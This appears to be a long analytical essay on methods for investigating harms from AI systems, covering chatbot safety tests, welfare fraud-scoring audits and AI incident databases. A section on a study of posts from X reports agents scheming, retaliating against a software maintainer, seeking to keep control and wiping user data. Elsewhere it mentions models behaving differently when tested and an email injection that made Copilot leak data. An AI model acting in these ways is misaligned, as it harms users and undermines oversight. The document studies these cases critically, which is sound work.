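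If an investigator tries 10,000 prompts and publishes the worst three answers, readers learn what the system can do but not how often it does it. Even a carefully counted rate applies only to the prompts tested. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not draw its 120 prompts at random from what teenagers type, so its figure of 41% does not measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to real teenagers' questions on the same subjects.

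The complaint is much weaker against a claim about what a system can do. When a company promises that a safeguard will protect children, one failure under realistic conditions is relevant however long it took to find, because a single gap can be enough to defeat the safeguard. CCDH also used plain prompts and did not try to trick the model.

The subjects of these tests also come up in real use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that meant roughly 1.2 million people a week.

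The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested a range of systems with multi-step attacks and found that the share of harmful responses varied between systems from under 2% to about two-thirds. Differences that large must partly reflect choices that the companies made. This is evidence against the objection that a determined tester can break any system and that breaking one therefore shows very little.

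The best answer to the complaint would be a test that took its prompts from real conversations users had agreed to share, in the same proportions as in everyday use. Such a test would also come closer to measuring the risk users face.

### Lying to a chatbot about one's age

An adult tester who registers as a 13-year-old is lying, usually in breach of the service's terms, and companies have sometimes sued testers. The Berkeley Protocol accepts that online investigators may need a false identity for their own security, but it warns against misrepresentation to obtain information. The warning is mainly about deceiving people, such as someone who accepts a friend request from an investigator posing as a sympathiser.

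A chatbot cannot be betrayed in that way, and an investigator who announced the test would learn only how the company treats announced tests. Lying about age is therefore easier to justify than most undercover work, as long as the investigator has no honest way to answer the question. An investigator who only wants to know how a model responds to a topic can use the API under their real name.

Tests that use invented users may still take up real people's time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which researchers posed as "Mimi", a 13-year-old in Dublin, and used OpenAI's official form to report 20 harmful answers. They received one reply in two weeks. If OpenAI's staff read the reports, they spent time on complaints from a child who did not exist. The test could not have worked without this deception,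 and 20 reports is a modest number, but sending thousands would have been hard to defend.

A simulated suicidal teenager could also prompt a company to call the emergency services. Testers should decide beforehand when to stop and how to call off an emergency response. On services with other human users, such as TikTok, testers using a fake child's account should watch but not talk to anyone. CCDH also sensibly switched off the setting on Mimi's account that lets OpenAI train its models on conversations.

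### What a published test should disclose

At a minimum, readers need the following to judge a test or repeat it:

- the product, the channel (app or API), the model name shown, and the dates
- each account's stated age, country, plan, settings and history, and how long any parent's account had been linked
- how the investigators chose the prompts, and when they decided to stop
- the number of trials, including failed and discarded ones, with separate results for plain and disguised requests
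- the coding rule, with borderline examples, and how often two people coding separately agreed
- who paid for the work
- the company's reply

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) does well by this standard. It gives its dates, account settings and main weaknesses. It also discloses that the institute did not calculate agreement between its raters and receives some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates.

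Publishing every prompt and answer would make a test easy to check, but when the subject is self-harm it could also give readers dangerous instructions and prompts for obtaining more. Investigators can instead publish the harmless prompts, describe the others by category, and give the full set to a second laboratory and to the company. They can also publish a hash of the complete file.

### When the company says it has fixed the fault

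Companies often respond to a critical test by saying they have since improved the product. OpenAI said this about the GPT-5 study, citing changes made in early October 2025. This may well be true, but it does not contradict a finding about what the system did in September. Investigators can make this clearer by writing "produced" with a date instead of "produces".

They should also not treat an old test as current. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the Family Online Safety Institute's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's parental controls came before ChatGPT for Teens. The drop from 53% harmful answers in the GPT-5 study to 41% in *Safety Not Found* is not evidence of improvement, because the first study used the API and the second used teenagers' accounts in the app.

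An investigator can ask the company what it changed, on what date and for which users, and then run the test again. The second test should include the original prompts and new ones on the same subjects that the company has not seen, since it may have blocked only the published examples. If 41% of answers were harmful before and none of 30 are afterwards, the rate has almost certainly fallen, though it could still be as high as 10%.

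Reuters ran this kind of check on Grok in January 2026, after X announced that it had restricted the editing of real people's pictures. Reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and to 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. The restriction clearly had not worked for these users. It is uncertain whether Grok improved between the rounds, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

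A second test by outsiders can show almost nothing about whether a company has repaired a rare fault. If the fault occurred in 1 in 10,000 trials before the claimed repair, an investigator who ran 300 trials afterwards would expect to see no failures even if the company had repaired nothing. Only the company's records of real conversations could show whether the repair worked, and until the company releases them, the investigator should report the repair as the company's claim.

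## Outcome data: showing discrimination by automated public decisions

Outside investigators can't query a welfare agency's fraud-scoring system the way they can a public chatbot. To find out whether the system discriminates, they have to compare its results for many people.

The comparisons investigators can make depend on what they obtain. Amnesty International's toolkit describes three scenarios, in which investigators have the code, model and data together, only the code, or only outcome data. It illustrates them with investigations in Rotterdam, France and Sweden by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands.

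### Three measures of fairness

Statisticians have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness for systems that flag people. The toolkit explains three:

- **Demographic parity:** the system flags the same share of each group.
- **Predictive parity:** of the people the system flags, the same share in each group have actually broken the rules. This share is the system's precision.
- **Equal false positive rates:** of the people who have done nothing wrong, the system flags the same share in each group.

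Suppose a system scores two groups of 1,000 people and misses no wrongdoer in either.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 50 |
| Rightly flagged | 20 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Share of the group flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 20 of 200 = 10% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| False positive rate | 180 of 980 = 18.4% | 45 of 995 = 4.5% |

The agency can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, while a civil rights organisation can also truthfully say that innocent people in group A are four times as likely to face an investigation as those in the other group.

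The agency could not satisfy both measures here even if it wanted to. If *p* is the share of a group who broke the rules, then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of wrongdoers caught

In group A *p* is 2%, and in group B it is 0.5%, so if the agency catches every wrongdoer in both groups with equal precision, the false positive rates must differ. If the agency cut group A's false positive rate to 4.5% and still caught all 20 wrongdoers, it would wrongly flag about 44 people, and precision in group A would rise to 31%.

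This conflict became famous in 2016, when the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected that measure and argued that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups.

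Human rights law treats a difference in treatment on grounds such as sex or ethnicity as discrimination if the difference has no reasonable and objective justification, but it does not prescribe a formula for testing this. A failed test of demographic parity shows the difference, while precision and error rates help show whether the agency can justify it.

### Rotterdam: code, model and data

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its welfare recipients by their supposed risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

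Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the source code and the model file. The city refused to release the training data, which consisted of records of past investigations. It sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts contained the records. Amnesty's toolkit lists the raw data among the materials Lighthouse obtained, but does not mention that the city released it by mistake. The most important column, showing who had broken the rules, was missing from the records.

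Lighthouse first ran the records through the model and compared how often members of each group scored in the top tenth, which is a test of demographic parity. It then made two copies of the records, identical except that everyone in one was a man and everyone in the other a woman, and scored both. Like a paired test of a chatbot, this separates the effect of gender from the effects of traits correlated with it.

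The two tests can give different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but making everyone a parent of one child raised the number of high scores by only about 9%. Most of the disparity therefore came from other characteristics that parents share. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original records and almost 0.02 higher when only gender was changed, so other characteristics had partly hidden the effect of gender.

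The effect of language was larger. When Lighthouse changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. It flagged an invented migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

These results show what raised a score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. Without the missing column, Lighthouse could not calculate precision or false positive rates for any group. The training data were also a poor basis for any prediction. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks. Only 52 were under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880, yet age affected the score more than anything else.

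Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had indicated the same. It had changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. When Lighthouse published its results, the city was designing a replacement and declined to share the details.

### France: code without data

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), scores more than 13 million households. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes how the newspaper *Le Monde* obtained the source code of three models in 2023. CNAF had hidden most of the variable names in the model then in use, so the journalists concentrated on its predecessor, used from 2014 to 2020, but they had no claimants' records to run through it.

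The older model is simple enough to work through by hand. It adds or subtracts points for 33 characteristics, each worth between −0.81 and +0.89, and converts the total, *x*, into a score between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A total of zero gives a score of 0.5. Nearly nine in ten of the people CNAF flagged scored at least 0.6. A score of 0.6 requires a total of about 0.41, so a single characteristic can be enough to reach it. A claimant with a score of 0.52 could reach 0.6 because she had last emailed the agency three or four months ago, and drop back below it a month later.

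The code shows directly that a low income and disability benefits were among the characteristics that raised the score. CNAF derived the points by applying logistic regression, a statistical method, to the results of past investigations. To estimate the combined effect, Lighthouse Reports constructed profiles of typical claimants. A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66. Lighthouse calculated these averages by giving equal weight to scores across the range between each profile's lowest and highest possible totals. Real claimants may cluster near one end of that range, so their average could differ.

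CNAF did release totals for its newer model. Of more than 700,000 investigations, 35% ended with the household repaying money, and 17% found that the agency owed the household money. In random checks from 2016 and 2017, about 15% of claimants owed money. Using the model therefore seems to have uncovered overpayments more than twice as often as random checks did, although the figures come from different years. CNAF did not break the totals down by group, so nobody outside the agency could calculate how often the model wrongly flagged disabled people compared with others.

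The agency did not answer the journalists' detailed questions. It said that its variables had a statistical basis and that it had no discriminatory intent. Its director confirmed that it had never audited a model for bias.

Fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International France, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that France's ombudsperson told the court the algorithm was discriminatory, and that CNAF acknowledged discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. La Quadrature, a digital rights group, is a plaintiff, so this is one side's summary of both documents. An internal study would still be valuable evidence, because CNAF has the results by group that the journalists lacked.

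CNAF published the source code of a rebuilt model on 15 January 2026 and began using it that month. Five days after publication, according to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), CNAF was still arguing in court that the disputed version's code should stay secret. CNAF (2025) told its ethics committee that the new model had 17 variables. CNAF (2026) planned to leave at least 24 months between two checks on the same household, instead of 12 or 18. The plaintiffs expected a public hearing in spring 2026. In April, CNAF described the new model as a way to correct errors in both directions.

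### The people nobody investigated

An agency's records normally cover only the people it investigated. In the example above, the records would show 250 investigations and 25 violations, with 10% precision in each group. The example also assumed that the system missed no wrongdoers, which a real agency cannot know from such records.

Suppose instead that 50 people in each group had broken the rules. The system would have missed 30 of them in group A and 45 in group B. The records would look the same, but the agency could no longer justify investigating group A more by saying that people in that group break the rules more often.

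If the agency then trains a new model on these records and counts everyone it never investigated as innocent, the model will rate group A as four times as risky (20 known violations against 5). The agency will then investigate group A even more and find more violations there.

Excluding people who were never investigated does not solve the problem if the agency chose its cases in different ways. Rotterdam's training data included people whom neighbours had reported anonymously and people from themed investigations, such as one of all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports points out that if tips uncover more violations than themed investigations do, and more of the tips concern women, a model will associate women with violations even if women and men behave alike.

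A random sample avoids this circularity because people are chosen regardless of how suspicious they look. If officials check 1,000 randomly chosen claimants, the share of each group found in violation estimates the share among all claimants in that group, including those the model would never flag. An investigator can then compare the model's choices with these estimates.

Officials still have to judge the randomly selected cases fairly, and "violation" needs a clear definition. Both conditions are especially hard to meet in policing. Police cannot search homes at random to find out who has committed a crime, so developers of prediction systems often use arrests or re-arrests as a proxy for crime. Arrests depend partly on where officers patrol, so a system that sends more officers to a district helps produce the arrest figures that appear to confirm its predictions.

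### Sweden: outcomes without code

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, refused for three years to give Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* anything useful about its risk-scoring models. It once withheld figures it had already published in its annual reports. However, an inspectorate that supervises the agency released its data on one model, which it had examined for a 2018 report.

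The data covered parents who had claimed an allowance in 2017 for staying at home with a sick child. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, officials had investigated 6,129 of them. The model had picked 5,082 of those, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. The data showed whether officials had found a mistake in each person's claim.

Lighthouse used the random group to estimate the makeup of all 977,730 applicants. Since 43.94% of the random group were men, for instance, it assumed that about 430,000 of the applicants were men. It could then calculate rates for people the model had not picked. The table gives each result as a ratio, so 1.5 means the first group's figure was one and a half times the second's.

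| Groups compared | Share selected | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is strongest for women. The model selected women more often than men, and its selections of women were correct less often, although women in the random sample had made no more mistakes than men. But if about a fifth of claims contain a mistake, as the agency's random checks suggest, that sample could have missed a gap of up to about five percentage points between women and men.

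The agency has a better defence for the other three groups, because the model was right about them somewhat more often than about the people they were compared with. If it had flagged them on weaker evidence, one would expect it to have been right less often. But Lighthouse Reports found that all these groups made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the people with mistakes in the random sample. So even if they did make more mistakes, that would not fully explain how often the model picked them.

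The agency's own fairness test was very lenient. A group failed the first step only if its share among the people selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse calculated that a model could pass while selecting nearly four times as many women as men. On the 2017 data, the only group to fail this step was people with a university degree, whose share had halved. That group passed the next step.

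A mistake in a claim is also not the same as fraud. In its public estimates, the agency counted any claim with two or more wrongly paid days as fraudulent, without investigating intent. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes counted as fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, just over 6% would have.

Försäkringskassan did not dispute the analysis, but replied that a wrongful selection is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is a weak defence, since a parent who has done nothing wrong still has to go through the investigation, and some people lose money they are entitled to as a result.

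Lighthouse published its findings in November 2024. Amnesty International called for an immediate end to the system, treating the tests as confirmation that it was disproportionately targeting marginalised groups. A member of Amnesty's lab had reviewed parts of the method beforehand, so its endorsement was not independent. The inspectorate had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but from the same data.

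Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025. The welfare agency stopped using the system during the inspection, and the authority closed the case that November without ruling on discrimination, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency said it wanted to assess whether the system complied with the EU's new AI regulation. It had no plans to bring the system back, partly because employers now report absences to it directly.

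Of the three investigations, the Swedish one produced the best evidence of unequal error rates with the least access to the system. This supports the premise that outsiders can observe a system's effects without seeing its code or model. But Lighthouse could not say which variables had caused the disparities, and it depended on a public body that had already obtained the data and was willing to share it.

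### The registered cars in Serbia

Statistics can show that a system treats a group worse without showing why. Serbia's Social Card registry, introduced by law in March 2022, automatically combines data from several government databases to help decide who qualifies for social assistance. If Roma families lost assistance more often than others, the government could answer that the records showed those families owned more property.

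A social worker told Amnesty International that someone living in extreme poverty might have several cars registered in their name that had been sold for scrap or no longer existed for some other reason. Social workers knew this and, before the registry, had disregarded the cars. The labour ministry replied that the law treated everyone alike and that it was entitled to use "true and accurate data", but according to the social worker, some of the data were inaccurate or out of date. Amnesty adds that many people from marginalised groups have low literacy, which makes it hard for them to keep their paperwork current or to appeal.

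No test of the software would have revealed this, because the software may have worked as its designers intended. The social worker's account shows how the harm can happen, but not how many families it has affected. To estimate that number, an investigator could take a sample of families who lost assistance because of a vehicle and check whether the vehicle exists.

Testimony helped in Rotterdam too. Lighthouse could not test every combination of the 315 variables, so it used interviews with more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations to choose which invented claimants to test.

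### Amnesty's call for a ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. The ban would cover profiles based on machine learning or on rules that officials wrote, even if a human makes the final decision. The accompanying press release, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), also calls on authorities to stop the development, production and sale of risk profiling systems until the ban is law.

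Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications and consulted nine academic experts, but did not investigate any new individual cases. It argues that data about past offences reflect past discrimination, so a profile built on them will always affect already marginalised groups most. Removing ethnicity from the data does not help, because postcodes, spending and missed appointments carry much the same information. Amnesty also argues that governments cannot justify the difference in treatment, because nobody can measure a person's risk of committing fraud, the predictions are inaccurate, and there is little evidence that they reduce crime or fraud. It concludes that risk profiling in these fields is inherently discriminatory.

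The cases in Rotterdam, France and Sweden all point in that direction. So does an internal British assessment from February 2024, which Computer Weekly also describes. The Department for Work and Pensions found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed in a model that vets benefit payments. But these are the systems that outsiders managed to get information about, so they are not a random sample. They show that discrimination is common enough to expect, but not that it is inevitable.

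Amnesty's claim about inaccuracy is also too sweeping. Checks prompted by CNAF's model apparently found overpayments at more than twice the rate of random checks. But CNAF reports that only 7% of the checks prompted by the model end in a finding of fraud, so the model is much better at finding mistakes than fraud. Amnesty replies that beating random selection is a shallow test, and that a government should have to show that its checks achieve their purpose. That seems right for a system that singles out poor and disabled people, but it is an argument about the burden of proof, which an agency could in principle meet.

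Attempts to remove bias from these models have a poor record. Rotterdam changed its variables four times and then gave up. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model from the start and adjusted its training data to remove a bias against people without Dutch nationality. In a live trial in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city dropped it. A well-chosen training sample is not enough either, since low income still raised the score in CNAF's models, which were built from random checks, unlike Rotterdam's. An agency could equalise false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but that would mean openly treating people differently because of their sex or origin.

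Under a ban, agencies would also need another way to choose whom to check. Random checks spread the burden evenly but find fewer violations. Anonymous tips reflect neighbours' prejudices. Sweden's use of employers' absence reports looks better, because it compares a parent's claim with a fact about that parent rather than with the behaviour of similar people. But Serbia's registry also relied on supposed facts about individuals, and some of them were wrong.

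The evidence justified switching off the Rotterdam and Swedish models. It does not prove that every risk profile must discriminate, and it includes no example of a successful repair. It best supports a rule that an agency may not use a profile until it has published error rates for each group, measured against a random sample. Whatever the outcome data, legislators could still go further and adopt Amnesty's ban on the principle that the state should not treat people as suspects for resembling others who broke the rules.

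## Field observers, volunteer reports and incident counts

Lighthouse Reports could compare error rates in Sweden because a public body already held a file on thousands of parents. Most people harmed by AI systems are not in any such file, so somebody has to notice the harm and report it. In human rights work, that person is often a local observer.

### What a field observer contributes

OHCHR's *Training Manual on Human Rights Monitoring* dates from 2001, when the UN was sending more and more staff into the field, partly to prevent abuses and build confidence. *The Monitoring Function*, the part of the manual on basic principles, asks these staff to collect information, notice patterns of conduct, identify the causes of problems and help solve them. Their presence can itself prevent abuse, because officials take more care when they know someone is watching. Mahony's *Proactive Presence*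 draws on nine missions and hundreds of interviews, and argues that unarmed observers deter abuse only if they actively work at it. OHCHR has since revised its manual and considers the standards equally applicable to other bodies that monitor human rights.

Human rights observers can visit a village or prison, but an AI system has no comparable site. Some people who work close to these systems, or to the people they affect, could do parts of the observer's job.

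| What an observer contributes | Who could do it for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, for long enough to know what is normal | Caseworkers who use a scoring system every day; gig workers who get their jobs and pay through an app | They may not know which changes come from the software |
| Trust | Support groups for chatbot users | Members hear one another's stories, which may shape their own |
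| Context | Caseworkers and clinicians | Each sees only their own cases, and an employer may forbid them to speak |
| Early notice | Gig workers; volunteers who donate their data | Volunteers differ from other users |
| Access to victims | Clinicians and support groups | Confidentiality, and victims who never seek help |
| Deterrence | Inspectors inside companies | The company may choose them or limit what they see |

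The social worker who told Amnesty about the scrapped cars in Serbia's registry was an observer of this kind. They knew both the families and the database, and someone who examined only one would probably have missed the error.

Gig workers can learn more by combining their records. In 2020, about 200 workers for Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, pooled screenshots of their pay after the company introduced a new pay formula. An MIT researcher found that about 40% of them were earning at least 10% less. Each worker alone had seen only some smaller payments, which could have had many explanations.

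A psychiatrist may be the first to notice that several patients with delusions had spent weeks talking to a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group that began in Canada in 2025, collects accounts from such people and their families. But psychiatrists and support groups mostly meet people who have come to harm, so they can't tell how many others had similar conversations without coming to harm.

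Data donation reaches people who are not in distress, though few of them may report anything. For a 2021 study of YouTube's recommendations, more than 37,000 volunteers installed a Mozilla browser extension that let them flag videos they regretted watching, but only about 1,700 flagged any. The rest may have had no regrets or may not have bothered to report them.

Deterrence is the hardest function of field observers to replace. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks for years. An inspector with similar access to an AI company could read its internal incident reports and question its engineers, an influence that a volunteer with a browser extension doesn't have. Observation may also change a model's behaviour in unhelpful ways, since some models act differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested.

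OHCHR's manual says that monitoring should reinforce the state's responsibility to protect human rights, not replace it. Volunteer reporting should not relieve AI companies of the duty to monitor their own systems either, although companies need outside reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

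### 698 incidents from posts on X

Many users already publish reports on their own initiative. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected reports of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Misaligned goals are those that differ from what a system's developers or deployers intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. Much of it involved agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files or sending emails.

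The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, use a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction, and include an image or a link to a chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep any doubtful posts, removed about 95% of them and left 183,420. These are posts the model kept as possibly relevant, although the study's abstract calls them transcripts.

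A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read any text in the images and scored each post from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained.

The total depends heavily on that threshold. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and a mundane explanation must be less plausible. But a post can score 5 even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and one of 7 only 30.

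The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. This case is well corroborated because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner later published its instructions. Some of the study's other examples are much weaker. The study counts one agent as power-seeking partly because the agent "admitted", when its user confronted it, to recommending a design that would keep it in control. Such confessions are poor evidence, as explained earlier.

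To test the model's scoring, two experts scored 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their combined score at 0.77. But the researchers had chosen the 52 posts partly to include examples of each behaviour, so the test does not show how often the model gives an ordinary post a high score. Only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more, so if the model wrongly gave a high score to one ordinary post in every thousand, about 180 of the 895 high scores would be wrong.

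Fake screenshots are another risk. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, and they looked into the background of some incidents themselves. They say some reports may still be fake and suggest that others using the data could contact the people who posted them.

Most of the harms in the 698 incidents were small or easy to reverse, and some entries describe only a lie that the user caught. The serious cases include a coding agent that destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work and another that wiped a user's whole drive.

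### What the fivefold rise measures

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number of negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The comparison makes it unlikely that people were simply talking more about the subject. It does not show that AI systems had become more likely to scheme, because a count of incidents is the product of three quantities:

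recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

The count of reported incidents can rise even if the risk in each use stays the same. It would rise fivefold if people used agents five times as much and reported the same share of incidents, or 4.9-fold if use tripled and the share reported grew by 63%.

Both the use of agents and the reporting of incidents probably grew. Several of the study's examples involve OpenClaw, a framework for running agents that came out in November 2025, so it could have contributed little to the first month's total. A post's score also depends on the quality of its evidence, not just on how badly the agent behaved. If users learned to post fuller screenshots, more posts would score 5 even if the agents' behaviour hadn't changed.

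Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or better reporting could explain the rise, and that their method cannot supply the denominator, the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison is fair, because regulators do not calculate a medicine's risk from such reports alone but can use a sudden cluster to decide what to investigate.

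### From a harm to a database entry

The share of harms that anyone records is probably small, and it varies a lot between groups. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The woman who lost her benefits because of a wrong fraud score could drop out at any of them:

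1. **Detection:** somebody has to notice the harm. She notices that her payments have stopped.
2. **Attribution:** somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. Her letter does not mention a score, so she blames the caseworker.
3. **Recording:** a record has to exist and survive. The agency may overwrite old scores.
4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach someone who will report it. She may be afraid to anger the agency that pays her.
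5. **Capture:** the database has to pick up the report. A story in a small local newspaper may escape it.
6. **Scope:** the report has to fit the database's definition. An editor may decide that a points system is not AI.

The effects of the filters multiply, so if one group's incidents are twice as likely as another's to pass each filter, they are 64 times as likely to pass all six (2^6). Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to do best at recording sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard, such as a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. They expect databases to miss slow, diffuse harms, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

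Companies' public disclosures rarely fill these gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that must file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in their filings. The law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, so the low figure doesn't show that they broke it.

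Collecting posts from X does not depend on a journalist taking an interest, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they found. But their method captures an incident only if the user has an account on X, recognises the behaviour as odd and is free to post about it. Many professional programmers are not free to do so. Many X users also work in technology, so the study probably over-represents coding agents and under-represents AI in healthcare or government.

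### Three incident databases

Researchers mostly use three public collections of AI incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries, runs one of them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 1,478 entries from another, AIAAIC. Mengesha and colleagues give figures for the other two, including the OECD's.

| | AI Incident Database (AIID) | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
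|---|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Alleged harms and near harms | Actual harms, with possible future harms listed separately as hazards | Public events that cause or could cause harm, and controversies |
| How entries get in | Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it | Language models sort groups of news articles | Anyone can submit a report, and staff review it |
| Number of entries in 2026 | 1,460 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,478 |

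The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents as the AIID, but these do not represent six times as many harms. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a death, the lawsuit that follows and the verdict may become separate incidents. The AIID's human editors produce cleaner entries, but they depend on what a small number of people happen to read. The AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases hold only what people have reported publicly or chosen to submit.

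The unit used to count incidents can be arbitrary. The study of posts on X counted 698 incidents, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the whole study as a single incident. The OECD's software also labelled one news article about the study a hazard, because it classified the article as reporting no direct harm.

There is no agreed way to count a harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Grok's sexualised images, for example, could count as one incident or as about three million.

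Totals from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Allmendinger and colleagues removed the OECD monitor's reports that described no actual harm, merged duplicates across the three databases, and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* analysed 9,705 entries from the same databases but kept the duplicates, so its total is not a count of distinct incidents.

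Databases may also mix harms that AI systems caused with weaknesses that researchers demonstrated. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a catalogue of 487 records about AI agents. It counts a coding agent's reported deletion of a company's live database in July 2025 as realised harm. Researchers also showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but the registry lists this only as a demonstrated weakness because nobody documented harm to a customer.

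This distinction changes the results a great deal. Security disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 of the 487 records but only five cases of realised harm. The other 202 records include 179 such cases. In total, 38% of the records involve realised harm. That percentage would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents became no safer, so Kumar and colleagues are right not to treat it as a failure rate.

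### Self-harm and chatbots in 2024 and 2025

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports 657 incidents in the AIID as of May 2024, and the number more than doubled over about two years. Finding out whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous requires comparing such a rise with the growth in exposure. This is fairly easy for self-driving cars in the United States, where companies must report crashes to a regulator and some publish the miles their cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues tried to make the same comparison for something much harder to observe.

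They looked at conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, to find out in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

The count began with incident databases, which can give a minimum number of harms. A language model searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because some entries describe many cases, the model also estimated the number of harms in each. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Taken literally, these totals mean the harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

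Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people. Three reported safety tests in which researchers deliberately elicited the harmful answers. The other three were composite stories, which describe a general problem instead of a single event. They were a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. OpenAI's estimate and the survey produced nearly all the apparent increase.

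Neither of these entries counts the harm in question, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking may get a good answer, and a harmful character may never have spoken to anyone at risk. Without the tests and composite stories, the AIID's total goes from two people to six. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates by hand, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

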